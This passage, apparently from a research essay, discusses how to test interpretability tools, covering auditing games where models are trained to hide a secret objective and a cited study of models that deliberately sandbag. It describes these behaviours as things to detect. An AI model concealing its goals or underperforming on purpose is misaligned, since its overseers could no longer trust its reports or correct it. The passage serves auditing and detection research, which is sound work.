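These figures weaken the tests, but they do not prove that ordinary features are meaningless. The soft-frozen version can still learn a good deal, because a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting position can turn by 37 degrees. If it starts at right angles to a true feature, it can reach a cosine of 0.6 with that feature. Anthropic's steering experiments on test awareness are less exposed to this criticism, because they compared the chosen features directly with random ones and found a difference in behaviour.

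### Finding a property that someone has hidden

Artificial activations do not come from a model or produce behaviour, so a more realistic test is an *auditing game*, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden property and another tries to discover it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the usual form, in which extra training gives the model a secret objective, secret knowledge or an odd habit, and teaches it to conceal this. Researchers then judge an interpretability tool by how much better investigators do with it than without it.

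Reliable success rates are hard to obtain from these games. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studies models that deliberately perform below their ability, used ten models and one team of investigators, and the paper says that this design cannot measure a detection rate. The investigators could not repeat the game because they would no longer be blind. Even ten correct verdicts out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate of 74%, which would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The paper also warns against relying on methods that work only after someone has revealed which models are sandbagging, since this is weak evidence that they would have worked in the blind game.

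Researchers also don't know how closely planted properties resemble natural ones. They usually plant a property by briefly training the model on a narrow set of examples, whereas a natural tendency to deceive would probably develop alongside everything else the model learns. A planted property might therefore leave a clearer trace, or one in a different part of the network. *Would this change your answer?* notes that results can vary considerably with the training method, and that it is unclear whether a tool's advantage extends to behaviour that nobody planted.

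Bellagroudi and Fassi's blind tests suggest a way to measure part of this problem. Researchers could plant the same property by several training methods, develop their tools on some of the resulting models, and reserve the others for the final test. A large drop in success on the reserved models would suggest that the tools had learned to recognise the training method. It would be encouraging if the drop were small, but the test would still cover only deliberately planted properties.
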